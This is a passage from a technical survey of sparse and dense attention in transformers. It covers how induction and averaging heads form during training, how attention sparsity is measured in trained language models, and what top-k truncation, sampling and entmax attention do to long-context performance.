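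In another task, where contexts that shared their most recent state tended to have similar continuations, the models kept using partial matches even when they had a start token. They gave more weight to a match on the most recent state than to one on the older state, and they beat Laplace-style smoothing with every fixed count tested. A hand-built circuit with only two adjustable numbers did equally well, which is good evidence that partial matching accounts for the result. The weight that these heads seem to leak onto partial matches therefore improves the models' predictions.

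### The same task with a diffuse pattern

A transformer can also predict Markov chains without selecting matches. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer models on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state chains, and varied the number of chains in the set. They traced the circuits by replacing the information carried by one connection at a time with an average and measuring how the predictions changed, and found four mechanisms.

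| | Estimate probabilities from the sequence | Recognise a chain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Using single states | The first layer averages over the whole sequence, and the model predicts from the overall frequencies | The model combines the same average with the current state to recall a stored chain |
| Using pairs of states | A statistical induction head averages over what followed the current state | The second layer averages over all neighbouring pairs, and the model uses the result to recall a stored chain |

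In both mechanisms that use pairs, the first layer attends sharply to the previous state. In the second layer, the statistical induction head concentrates on matches, while the head that recognises a chain attends diffusely over the sequence. The diffuse average works only because a feed-forward layer first encodes each pair as a unit. If each pair's first and second states were recorded separately, the average would give how often each state occurs, but not which states occur together.

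Gibson and colleagues tested the role of this average by taking it from a chain B sequence and inserting it into a model processing a chain A sequence. The model then predicted with chain B's transition probabilities, so the later layers use the average to identify the chain.

The diffuse pattern extends to chains the model hasn't memorised. Gibson and colleagues also forced the second layer to attend uniformly, which rules out a statistical induction head. The models could still learn to predict new chains if the residual stream had about 100 dimensions, one for each possible pair of ten states, and the training set was diverse enough. So a model can estimate the same transition probabilities either by selecting matches or by averaging over all tokens and leaving the selection to a feed-forward layer.

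### Counting records in a long text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found heads in full-sized language models that average over a group of tokens. They scattered similar records through a long text and asked the models how many there were. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B can either answer immediately or reason in writing first.

When the models answered immediately, some heads spread the attention they gave to records as widely as if about 80% of the records had shared it equally. This figure doesn't measure how much attention went to the rest of the text. Switching off 32 of these heads in Qwen changed its answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Switching off six in Gemma changed its answer by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for randomly chosen heads.

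An average gives shares rather than counts, but the models seem to compensate by storing a rough running count at each record. In principle, the average of these counts is enough to recover the total *N*, since the average of the numbers from 1 to *N* is (*N* + 1)/2. But the stored counts overlapped a lot, and the answers were unreliable. In texts of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy over 12 groups of models was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with 20.

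When the models reasoned first, they listed the records one by one, and some heads attended mainly to the next record on the list. Reasoning first raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. For counting, a series of lookups therefore worked much better than one broad average.

### Intermediate entropies

An attention row with an entropy of 3.0 can spread its weight equally over 20 tokens, which looks like selecting a group. A row of 1,000 tokens can have the same entropy with 66% of the weight on one token and the other 34% spread evenly over the remaining 999, which looks like an imperfect lookup of a single token. Doubling all the scores before the softmax distinguishes the two, because the first row's entropy stays at 3.0 while the second's falls below 0.01.

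Even when a head spreads its weight evenly over a group, though, it can have failed to single out the one token it needed. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) makes a similar point about sharp patterns, noting that low entropy doesn't establish that the attended tokens are relevant. Suppose a log file has a status line for each of 20 test runs, and a head gives each line 5% of its weight. If the question is what share of the runs failed, the average of the value vectors gives the answer. If the question is whether run 14 failed, the head has found the status lines but hasn't picked out the one for run 14, and the average doesn't give the answer unless all 20 runs had the same result.

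## Which pattern training produces, and when

Training starts from a dense attention pattern. Researchers can follow the training of small transformers step by step to check whether it always produces sparse patterns or can produce others.

### A dense start and an end out of reach

Before training, a head's parameters are small random numbers. Its scores are therefore all close to zero and its weights nearly equal. To leave this uniform pattern, training has to find out which scores to raise. If $o$ is the head's weighted average of value vectors, raising one score changes it at the rate

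$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j - o)$$

At the start of training, $a_j$ is $1/n$, so with 1,000 tokens, the derivative of the output with respect to one token's score is a thousandth of the difference between that token's value vector and the average. The signal about which token matters is weak, and longer contexts weaken it further.

The same formula slows the last part of training. Once one token has nearly all the weight, $o$ is almost equal to its value vector and every other $a_j$ is almost zero, so changing any score has almost no effect. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) points out that an exactly sparse pattern needs score gaps that grow without limit. If 999 tokens share the same score, another token's score must be 11.5 higher to get 99% of the weight and 16.1 higher to get 99.99%, and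 no finite gap gives it 100%.

*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) proves that gradient descent can keep moving towards this limit indefinitely. The attention parameters grow without bound, while their direction converges to one that separates the best token from the rest. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) finds the same growth for data in which each sequence contains exactly one relevant token. In practice, the gaps between scores stay finite because training stops after a finite number of steps and weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero.

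### From pooling to copying

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies how a head learns to attend to the previous token, which is the first half of an induction circuit. The model has one layer with one head and reads 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five. At each position it has to output the previous token, except at the first position, where it has to output the last token in the sequence.

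Two numbers describe the head's pattern. Apart from scaling, the pattern is

$$A = p\,U + c\,C$$

where *U* is the uniform pattern, with 1/25 everywhere, and *C* puts all the weight on the previous token. The number *p* measures pooling and *c* measures copying. In softmax attention the weights sum to 1, so *p* + *c* = 1 and the head can only copy more by pooling less. In linear attention the two numbers are independent and both can be zero.

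Lavie and colleagues calculate which pattern is most probable after training on a given number of sequences. The data favour patterns that predict the right tokens, and do so more strongly as sequences are added. The prior, which comes from assuming random parameters before training, favours patterns that need only small scores. For softmax attention, the prior's penalty is proportional to the square of the score gap. Giving the previous token half the weight requires a gap of 3.2. Giving it 99% requires a gap of 7.8, which makes the penalty about six times as large. The penalty for an exactly sparse pattern would be infinite.

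With little data, the best softmax attention pattern is close to uniform, so the head pools across tokens. As data are added, a second good solution appears, in which the head copies, and the patterns in between are worse than either. The two solutions are equally good at about 300 training sequences. Beyond that, copying is better, so the best pattern jumps from pooling to copying and the error drops abruptly. Physicists call this kind of jump a first-order phase transition.

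Linear attention has no such jump. With about 20 sequences, the layer contributes nothing. The formula for linear attention predicts that pooling begins at about 23 sequences, although Lavie and colleagues place the change in their trained models near 100. The copying pattern then sharpens gradually, and pooling declines from about 400 sequences. Linear attention learns pooling first. A softmax head pools before it has learned anything, so a near-uniform softmax pattern is weak evidence that the head has learned to average.

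The theory's predictions matched the experiments well. For each dataset size, Lavie and colleagues trained ten models with Adam, the usual optimiser. They then trained the models further with a noisy form of gradient descent designed to sample parameters with the probabilities the theory assigns. For softmax attention, both methods matched the theory closely at every size. For linear attention, they excluded Adam runs that got stuck in a worse solution, and between 300 and 600 sequences the sampled patterns partly departed from the two-number description. The two checks aren't fully independent, because the sampling runs started where the Adam runs ended.

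The 300 sequences are the amount of data, and each point is a separate model trained to the end, so the jump doesn't show that a single model pools first and copies later. Edelman and colleagues did find that order in models trained on Markov chains. The models first ignored the context, then predicted from the overall frequencies of the states in it, and only later from which states had followed the current one.

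### The delay before selection

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies how long a model takes to leave the uniform pattern. The input is a sequence of *n* random vectors with *d* entries each, and the correct output is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The simplest model learns one score for each position and one matrix that maps the weighted average of the vectors to an output. It has to learn both to attend to the last vector and to apply the right function to it.

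Each half of the problem makes the other harder. While the matrix is still zero, attending to the right vector doesn't improve the answer, so the scores get no signal. While attention is uniform, the right vector makes up only 1/*n* of the average, so the matrix learns slowly. Let *w* measure how much of the correct matrix the model has learned, and let $\Delta$ be the score gap between the last vector and the others. Early in training, they grow at the rates

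$$\dot w \approx \frac{1+\Delta}{n\sqrt d}, \qquad \dot\Delta \approx \frac{w}{n\sqrt d}$$

The matrix changes first, which allows the score gap to grow, and the growing gap then makes the matrix change faster. As a result, the error stays on a long plateau and then drops suddenly. The plateau's length is roughly proportional to $n\sqrt d$, so doubling the sequence length $n$ roughly doubles it. In simulations, the plateau's length grew as $n^{0.99}d^{0.49}$.

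Repeating the relevant vector in a sequence shortens the plateau in two ways. With *B* copies among *n* positions, uniform attention already gives the vector *B*/*n* of the weight, which shortens the plateau by a factor of *B*. The target pattern is also less sparse, so the model has less to learn.

Repetition between sequences works less directly. If one particular vector fills the relevant position in a share *r* of the training sequences, the matrix soon learns to handle that vector. Attending to the right position then becomes useful, and the resulting attention helps the matrix learn everything else. According to Zucchet and colleagues, the wait shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{r^2d+(1-r)^2}$, which is about four for *d* = 64 and *r* = 0.5. The gain also appears on test data without repetition, but it is temporary because learning is slower in the long run.

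An ordinary transformer with two layers and four heads also had a plateau and a sudden drop, but the length of the plateau scaled with different exponents. It grew as $n^{0.80}d^{1.29}$ when the relevant position varied and a marker identified it. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent made the plateau much longer.

They then tested a task that needs an induction head. The model reads pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one pair, and has to give the second token of that pair. Doubling the number of pairs made the ability take almost five times as long to appear, perhaps because two layers have to learn sparse patterns together. Repetition within sequences made it appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across sequences up to twice as soon. With too much repetition, the model learned shortcuts, such as answering with the most frequent second token, that failed on unrepeated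 data.

Language models behave somewhat differently. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on a billion tokens of web text and also examined published models with up to 7 billion parameters. They found that the number of updates before induction heads appear is approximately

$$\frac{e^{13.26}}{(\text{batch size})^{0.37}\,(\text{context length})^{0.62}}$$

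With batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, that is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed onsets, measured in tokens, correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

In this formula, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates before onset by about a third, whereas in the single-position task it doubled the wait. A longer sequence in that task only adds irrelevant vectors, while longer text gives the model more tokens to predict in each update and more repeated pairs to learn from. Measured in tokens read, the onset still comes about 30% later with each doubling.

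When Aoyama and colleagues raised the share of texts with repeated pairs, induction heads grew faster and became stronger, but the point in training when they began to form didn't change significantly. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads never formed.

Comparing many training runs can show when to expect a first-order jump, even if the loss gives no warning. The formula thus also qualifies what Lavie and colleagues conclude from their theory, that such a jump is inherently unpredictable because nothing observable changes beforehand.

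### One pattern after another

When a task needs several sparse patterns, transformers tend to learn them in order of importance. Yüksel and colleagues generated sequences in which the next token depends on the last 12 tokens, divided into three groups of four. Nearer groups have more influence. A one-layer model with three heads can solve the task by having each head average over a different group. The patterns are sparse because each head uses four tokens however long the sequence is.

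| Training step | What the three heads attend to |
|---|---|
| 0 | All heads attend uniformly |
| 60 | All heads attend mostly to the nearest group |
| 300 | One head has moved to the second group |
| 1,000 | Each head has its own group |

All three heads first learn the same pattern because it reduces the error most. Later, small differences between them grow until one head shifts its attention to the next group. During the shift, it still puts some weight on the nearest group, and training adjusts the other heads' value matrices to cancel the unwanted contribution. If the heads start out identical, they never separate and the model learns only the first pattern.

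The model's predictions go through the same stages. During training, they most closely match the predictions of a model that can read only four tokens, then eight, then 12. Yüksel and colleagues saw fewer stages when they used less training data. A model trained on 600 samples attended to the first two groups and gave the third very little weight. A sparse pattern may therefore be absent only because there was too little data to learn it.

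In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the position of the relevant token varies. Their analysis also predicts that heads go through a phase without specialisation, then align with the hidden signals one at a time.

### Focus and dilution

Attention can sharpen unevenly during training. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which attention concentrates on the most frequent token and later moves away from it. They trained one-layer transformers on Markov chains with four tokens, whose frequencies were 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%. The next token depends only on the current one, so the task doesn't require attending to the most frequent token.

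The cycle has four stages:

1. The token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, line up along a single direction, with lengths that reflect the tokens' frequencies. The attention parameters hardly change.
2. The attention parameters grow quickly. The score for a pair of tokens is proportional to the product of their frequencies, so every query gives its highest score to the most frequent token. In the experiment, this focus grew between steps 350 and 550.
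3. The growing attention changes the embeddings in turn. Those of the rarer tokens shrink, and their focus on the most frequent token weakens, while the most frequent token attends increasingly to itself.
4. Small differences among the rarer tokens allow a second embedding direction to grow. The cycle then repeats with the next most frequent token.

Chen and colleagues found similar changes in the same kind of one-layer model trained on WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and TinyStories (simple stories). In one WikiText example, the token "continue" first attended mostly to whitespace, then lost that focus and finally attended to itself. The theory in *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had predicted that attention becomes sparse while a model learns the most salient tokens, and denser again as it learns less salient ones.

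In this work, attention can "focus" on one token and still be dense. The model that Chen and colleagues analyse has no information about positions, so every copy of a token gets the same score. If a token makes up 75% of the text, complete focus on it would spread the weight evenly over all those positions, and the pattern would stay dense as the text grows. The cycle shows that attention can narrow to one kind of token just because that token is common, so a strong preference early in training need not be a useful lookup.

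### When either pattern would work

In the copy task, only a sparse pattern gives the right answer. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a problem that many patterns solve equally well, to find out whether training favours sparse patterns for other reasons. The model has one score and one value vector for each token, and the average of the value vectors, weighted according to the scores, has to point in a fixed target direction. A uniform pattern works if the plain average of the value vectors points in that direction, and a sparse one works if a single value vector does.

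Let $u_j$ measure how far value vector *j* points in the target direction, and let $\bar u$ be the average of these numbers under the attention weights. Gradient descent changes the scores and the value vectors at the rates

$$\dot s_j \propto a_j\,(u_j - \bar u), \qquad \dot u_j \propto a_j$$

Training raises the attention score of a token whose value vector is better than average. The higher score gives the token more weight, which makes its value vector improve faster, so a small initial lead keeps growing. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion prove that with logistic loss, the two-class version of the loss that language models use, one token ends up with all the weight. If all scores start equal, it is the token with the best random initial value vector.

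The proof guarantees only very slow sharpening. Its upper bound on the ratio of another token's attention weight to the winning token's falls as 1/log *t*, where *t* is training time. With squared error, the pattern sharpens only partly, because the training signal fades once the prediction is accurate. Varre and colleagues didn't see the effect when they replaced the softmax with a function such as the sigmoid, which treats each score separately instead of comparing a token with the average.

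They also trained a classifier on sequences in which every token reveals the correct class. The softmax model with one head relied on so few tokens that changing one often reversed its answer, even though a uniform pattern would be safer because it draws on all the tokens. Adding heads and layers reduced this weakness, because different heads came to rely on different tokens.

The bias seems to carry over to large models. Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention. Heads in the softmax model put a clearly larger share of their weight on the top-scoring token than heads in the sigmoid model did. Some of the sparsity in language models therefore comes from softmax itself, regardless of what the text requires.

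### What separates the two outcomes

Attention heads often pool densely before they learn to select, but in linear regression training ends with dense pooling. He and colleagues found that training drove the key-query scales of paired heads towards zero. The loss can't explain this difference. The regression experiments use squared error, but so do Lavie and colleagues, Zucchet and colleagues, and the simplified analysis by Yüksel and colleagues, and in all three the head learns to select.

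The pattern depends on how many tokens the answer requires and whether that number grows with the context. In the copy task, one token contains the whole answer and the other 24 add only noise, so any weight on them increases the error. In regression, every pair in the prompt gives new information about the same coefficients, so a head that ignored most pairs would lose useful data. In Markov chains with unknown transition probabilities, the answer depends on all the matches and nothing else, so a statistical induction head learns to select tokens but still ends up with a dense pattern. If any one token would be enough, the task doesn't determine the pattern, and the softmax and the loss make a sparse one more likely.

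Language models have to solve all these kinds of problem at once, and their attention does become sparser early in training. *$S^3$* (2026) followed Pythia-1.4B, a language model with published training snapshots, on ten fixed texts of 1,024 tokens. All of the fall in average attention entropy happened in about the first 2% of training steps. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) also reports an early fall in a 16-layer model, but the entropy of every head in layer 1 stayed near 1 throughout training. A fall in the average therefore doesn't mean that every head is becoming sparse.

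*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* found that models trained on longer sequences had sparser attention at every length tested. The third view would predict this, since the wider score gaps that long contexts require also sharpen attention on short texts.

Results from one- and two-layer models predict the course of training in larger models better than its timing. Much larger models also start with uniform attention and form induction heads suddenly, but the effects of context length and repetition already differ between the toy tasks and real text. Nobody has shown that heads in large models separate by the same process as the three heads in Yüksel and colleagues' experiment. The rule about how many tokens the answer needs is also less strict in a full transformer, where a feed-forward layer can do the selecting instead, as in Gibson and colleagues' models with uniform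 attention.

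## How sparse attention is in trained language models, and what is lost when small weights are dropped

Training makes attention in language models sparser on average, but the average doesn't show how many tokens each head uses or whether the model needs the remaining small weights. To find out, researchers have surveyed the attention patterns of trained heads and tested what a model can still do when the small weights are dropped.

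### Surveys of trained heads

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, in which each token can attend to the whole text, including what comes after it. In 2020, Ramsauer and colleagues, whose counts for BERT's last layers came up earlier, sorted all of the model's heads into four classes by the median number of tokens needed for 90% coverage.

| Class | Tokens needed, of 512 | Where the class is common |
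|---|---|---|
| I | More than 256 | Lowest layers, above all the first |
| II | 64 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| III | 16 to 64 | Last layers |
| IV | 16 or fewer | Layers 6 to 8 |

The sparsest heads are in the middle layers, so attention doesn't simply get sparser with depth. Ramsauer and colleagues suspected that heads in the last layers gather information for the task. In a smaller BERT they tracked during training, many middle-layer heads moved into class IV after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, just as the loss dropped, and hardly changed afterwards.

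They proposed replacing the broadest heads with ones whose weights follow a bell curve over positions. Training sets the centre and width of each position's curve, so the weights don't depend on the input text. For 512 tokens this takes 1,024 parameters per head, compared with 98,304 in the query and key matrices of a BERT head. The proposal assumes that slight differences between broad weights don't matter, which is risky because the paired heads that solve linear regression depend entirely on such differences.

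Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, also attends most broadly in its first layer. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* measured how many tokens it takes to cover 75% of the attention weight at the last token of 50 texts, each made of 4,000 tokens of Wikipedia snippets. Deeper layers needed only a small number. The 75% threshold is lenient, since it leaves out up to a quarter of the weight, wherever that weight falls.

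Yang and Li surveyed newer models, including GPT-OSS and Qwen3, on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. In each row of attention weights, they counted the weights that were at least a tenth of the largest. In each of five models, the count grew more slowly than the text in at least 96% of the heads they could assess. The count was typically 1 to 7 in concentrated heads, and 12 to 19 at the longest lengths in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, which have many broad heads.

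These counts are small, but a small count can leave most of the weight in the tail, the tokens that don't stand out. In the bright-spot row, four tokens stand out but hold only 23% of the weight. Yang and Li found that the largest weight can fall as a text gets longer while the count stays low, so the tail's share can grow without any change on a heat map. Their attempt to predict coverage at 128,000 tokens from scores at 4,000 failed for this reason.

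### Keeping only the top tokens

Experiments usually drop small weights with the top-*k* selection described earlier. In most of these experiments, the model reads the prompt with full attention and uses top-*k* selection only while generating its answer.

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* tested this on a version of Llama-3-8B trained for long contexts, using RULER, a set of 13 mostly synthetic tasks, at lengths from 8,000 to 131,000 tokens. At every length, the model reached 95% of its full-attention score while keeping 1% of the tokens or fewer. But eight of the 13 tasks involve finding planted sentences, and the share of tokens needed differs enormously between tasks.

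| Task | Share of tokens needed for 95% of the full score | Average attention entropy | Equivalent number of equally weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one planted sentence | 0.001% | 1.93 | 7 |
| Trace a chain of variables | 0.11% | 2.11 | 8 |
| Answer questions about a document | 0.23% | 2.27 | 10 |
| Find planted sentences in harder versions | 0.27% | 2.33 | 10 |
| Find the most frequent words | 8.87% | 2.68 | 15 |

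Entropy ranks the tasks correctly but greatly understates how much they differ. From the first task to the last, the equivalent number of tokens only doubles, while the share needed rises almost 9,000-fold. The entropy is an average over heads, so a few broad heads that matter for counting words would barely change it.

The scores at the longest length, 131,000 tokens, are also erratic. The model scored 73.6 when it kept 128 tokens per query, 58.5 when it kept 8,192, and 75.2 with full attention. Keeping 64 times as many tokens shouldn't lower the score by 15 points, so small differences at this length are weak evidence of a real effect.

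In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from five families and concluded that models could do without dense attention entirely. Their main example, Qwen3.5-27B, stayed within about two points of full attention on long-context retrieval, competition mathematics and software repair when it kept only 2% of the tokens, which they call 50-fold sparsity. On a hard subset of RULER, it matched full attention with a few dozen retrieved tokens plus the first 64 tokens of the text.

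The software result is less solid than it sounds because the comparison covers only 58 of the agent's 114 bug reports and feature requests, those on which all three settings produced a patch that could be scored. On those 58, the agent solved 77.6% with full attention and 75.9% with the 2% setting, a difference of one task. When Joshi and colleagues added 12 tasks on which at least one run had used up its allowed turns, the figures fell to 71.4% and 67.1%. Runs with truncated attention got stuck repeating the same commands slightly more often.

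Smaller models lose much more. Most of the figures below come from *Stratified Sparse Attention*, a later paper by several of the same researchers. The figure for Qwen2.5-1.5B comes from Joshi and colleagues. In every row, the model selects the top 2% by exact score.

| Model and task | Full attention | Top 2% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, hard RULER tasks, 32,000 tokens | 60 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard RULER tasks, 32,000 tokens | 88.8 | 78.8 |
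| Llama-3.1-8B, hard RULER tasks, 128,000 tokens | 71.3 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, hard RULER tasks, 128,000 tokens | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, AIME 2025 | 54.2 | 36.5 |

Qwen3.5-9B loses nothing on RULER and 18 points on mathematics, so robustness on retrieval is a poor guide to robustness on long reasoning.

These experiments could also show whether the patterns are sparse in the sense used here. If a task needs a fixed number of tokens, longer texts should tolerate losing a larger share of their tokens. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this with six methods of restricted attention on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Joshi and colleagues saw no such trend between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated truncation less well as texts grew longer. With 2% of the tokens, it retained 89%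 of its full score at 32,000 tokens, 83% at 64,000 and 79% at 128,000, although the number of tokens it kept had quadrupled. Ministral-3-3B showed no steady decline, so the effect of text length seems to depend on the model and the tasks.

### Tasks that need the tail

Nawrot and colleagues sort tasks by how hard the relevant information is to locate and by scope, meaning how much of that information the model has to process. Naming the ten most frequent words in a list and identifying which chapters of a story contain no purchases are both high-scope tasks. None of the sparse attention methods they tested for processing prompts worked well on every task.

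*vAttention* (2025) credits *MagicPIG* (2024) as the first work to point out the problem with keeping only the tokens with the largest attention weights. *MagicPIG* instead samples tokens at random, favoring those that better match the query, and then corrects for the unequal probabilities. When it sampled directly from the attention weights, the error in the head's output was up to four times smaller than with the top tokens. The practical version, which uses hashing to avoid computing every score, beat top-token selection on two aggregation tasks.

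The bright-spot row shows why sampling helps. Suppose one component of the value vectors is 1 for 30% of the 1,996 dim tokens and 0 for all other tokens, including the four bright ones. The full head returns 0.23. The top 100 tokens are the four bright ones and 96 dim ones. If the head keeps only these, the bright tokens hold 86% of the weight after rescaling, and the head returns about 0.04, which is always too low. If the head instead draws 100 tokens at random in proportion to their weights and averages their value vectors, the result is 0.23 on average, with a typical error of 0.04.

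Newer methods combine the two approaches. *vAttention* keeps the top tokens and samples uniformly from the rest. *Stratified Sparse Attention* samples the rest according to approximate scores and divides each sampled token's weight by its probability of selection. Both recover much of the loss. At 50-fold sparsity, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 63% of its full-attention score on the hard RULER tasks with top tokens alone, and nearly all of it with *vAttention*. On AIME, stratified sampling raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 48.3 to 59.8 and Qwen3.5-4B's from 36.5 to 50.0. But at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored lower with stratified sampling (47.5) than with exact top-token selection (56.1), which has the advantage of using the true scores.

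Joshi and colleagues conclude from the success of sampling that attention need not be dense, and that the problem lies in how the tokens are selected. They are right about how much the model has to read, which is only 2% of the tokens, but the sample is useful because it estimates a sum over all of them. If a random sample can stand in for the tail, then the tail as a whole was essential even though no particular token in it was, as the statistics view predicts.

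They also argue from principle that dense attention is unsuited to long contexts. A head's output has *d* entries, so once there are more than *d* + 1 tokens, some different attention patterns must produce the same output. The theorem is correct, but losing the individual weights is a problem only if a later layer needs them. For example, a head can compute what share of a thousand reviews are positive without preserving a thousand separate weights in its output.

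### Why the dropped weight doesn't determine the error

It is tempting to assume that dropping 10% of the weight causes an error of about 10%. Yang and Li show what is missing from this. Let *p* be the total weight of the kept tokens, $\tilde o$ the average of their value vectors after rescaling, and $\bar v_T$ the weighted average of the dropped value vectors. The full output is a mixture of the two averages, and subtracting it from the truncated output gives the error:

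$$o = p\,\tilde o + (1-p)\,\bar v_T, \qquad \tilde o - o = (1-p)\,(\tilde o - \bar v_T)$$

If the kept weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the error in the head's output is the total dropped weight multiplied by the difference between the average of the value vectors it kept and the average of those it dropped. Three cases show the range of this error when the kept average has length 1 and the dropped weight is 10%.

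| Dropped value vectors | Error with rescaling | Error without rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Average to the same vector as the kept ones | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cancel each other | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average to the opposite of the kept ones | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose the kept attention weights sum to 0.9 and are rescaled to sum to 1. If the dropped value vectors, multiplied by their weights, sum to zero, the rescaled output has the right direction but is 11% too long. Without knowing the value vectors, we can only say that the error is at most twice the dropped weight times the length of the longest value vector.

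Yang and Li also examined the dropped part of attention in five trained models. They kept the top 64 tokens of 4,000-token texts and added various vectors to the truncated output. Adding the true weighted sum of the dropped value vectors removed the error completely, as the algebra requires. Adding a random vector of the same length made the error 41% larger than adding nothing, which is what a vector at right angles to the dropped part would do. Adding the dropped sum from a different document made it 44% larger, so the dropped part is not an offset that is the same for any text.

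An error in one head's output may not affect the answer. Yang and Li built a compression method that stores a summary of the dropped tokens in place of one kept token. With half of the stored tokens kept, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on RULER rose by 0.1 points at 64,000 tokens and 0.35 at 128,000, but neither change was statistically significant.

### When truncation should help

Dropping small weights can even improve the output if the tokens that carry them are noise. Yang and Li prove this for their planted token. In the earlier example, that token had the highest score among 100,000 tokens but only 1.8% of the weight. If the head keeps only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the planted token's share rises to about 86%.

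Whether that is an improvement depends on the target. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the ideal output that comes from the planted token, and let the rest come from the average value vector of the other tokens. A pure lookup has $\alpha = 1$, and a pure average over the background has $\alpha = 0$. If we ignore random variation in the value vectors, the error is proportional to the difference between $\alpha$ and the planted token's weight.

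| Ideal output | Error with full attention | Error with the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The planted token ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| The background average ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The two methods are equally good when $\alpha$ is halfway between the two weights, here about 0.44. By the theorem, this holds for long contexts if the planted token scores high enough to rank near the top but still gets almost no weight under full attention, and if the other kept tokens share their weight fairly evenly. In a simulation, the better method switched once, as predicted.

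Real tasks didn't show this pattern. Yang and Li estimated a quantity like $\alpha$ for retrieval and aggregation tasks in a language model and compared full attention with exact top-token selection. The estimate varied between tasks, but the difference in accuracy didn't change sign as predicted, and the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. Yang and Li conclude that one number is too crude to describe a real task. Another possible reason is that a model's later layers have learned to work with the outputs of full attention. If a head has always returned 1.8% of a planted value vector, the next layer may already amplify it, so returning 86% isn't obviously better.

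The theorem still explains why experiments on different tasks can give opposite results about truncation. On a benchmark made mostly of retrieval tasks, truncation will look harmless or even helpful, regardless of how it affects the heads that average.

### Models trained with exact zeros

Designers can train a model to set small attention weights to zero itself, instead of dropping them after training. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) replaces softmax with entmax, which, like sparsemax, gives low-scoring tokens a weight of zero. An irrelevant token added to the text then leaves the other tokens' weights unchanged if its score is low enough, whereas under softmax it would always lower them.

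A fixed entmax can zero too many tokens in a long text, or too few. Their adaptive version therefore multiplies the scores by

$$\delta + \beta\,(\log n)^{\gamma}$$

before applying entmax, where *n* is the number of tokens. Each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the current token, so the inverse temperature can rise or fall with length as the head requires. In a language model with 120 million parameters, heads learned clearly different growth rules, and plain growth with log *n* fitted many of them poorly.

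The experiments used small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens and tested on longer ones. They also used language models with 420 million parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. The table includes SSMax, the softmax whose inverse temperature grows with log *n*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Test, with length relative to training | Softmax | SSMax | Fixed entmax | Adaptive entmax |
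|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall stored pairs, 1,024 times | 3.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 95.3% |
| Reverse a sequence, 4 times | 0% | 0% | 28.5% | 96.4% |
| Sort a sequence, 4 times | 0% | 0% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Language model: find a planted item, 8 times | 0.8% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| Language model: harder version, 4 times | 0% | 14.8% | 7.2% | 25.4% |
| Language model: perplexity on research papers, 8 times | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 |

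For retrieval, the scaling matters at least as much as the exact zeros. On the planted item, fixed entmax does hardly better than softmax, while SSMax, which has no zeros, gets three quarters right. A model trained to keep exactly 32 tokens fails at recall even sooner, scoring 6.2% at four times the training length. For perplexity, fixed entmax does nearly as well as the adaptive version, so the zeros matter more than the scaling. Half the heads in these models have a penalty that grows with distance, and combined with entmax it cuts off everything beyond a certain range, so some of the benefit may come from ignoring distant text.

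On other tasks, adaptive entmax has no lead. On copying at 64 times the training length, SSMax gets 95.8%, while adaptive entmax gets 86.6%, about the same as softmax. None of the models can sort sequences at eight times the training length. In a separate test with five training runs, Yang and Li found that entmax had an advantage at four and eight times the training length but no clear advantage at 16 or 32 times.

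On short texts, the 420-million-parameter models did about equally well with and without exact zeros in their attention weights. Exact zeros therefore don't prevent models of this size from learning ordinary language modelling. But a model trained with zeros can adapt its computation to them, so its success doesn't show that small weights are useless in softmax models.

### What success under truncation establishes

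If a model's score doesn't drop after truncation, the dropped weights weren't necessary for that task, though the model may still have used them when they were available. The experiments also don't rule out dense computation in several places.

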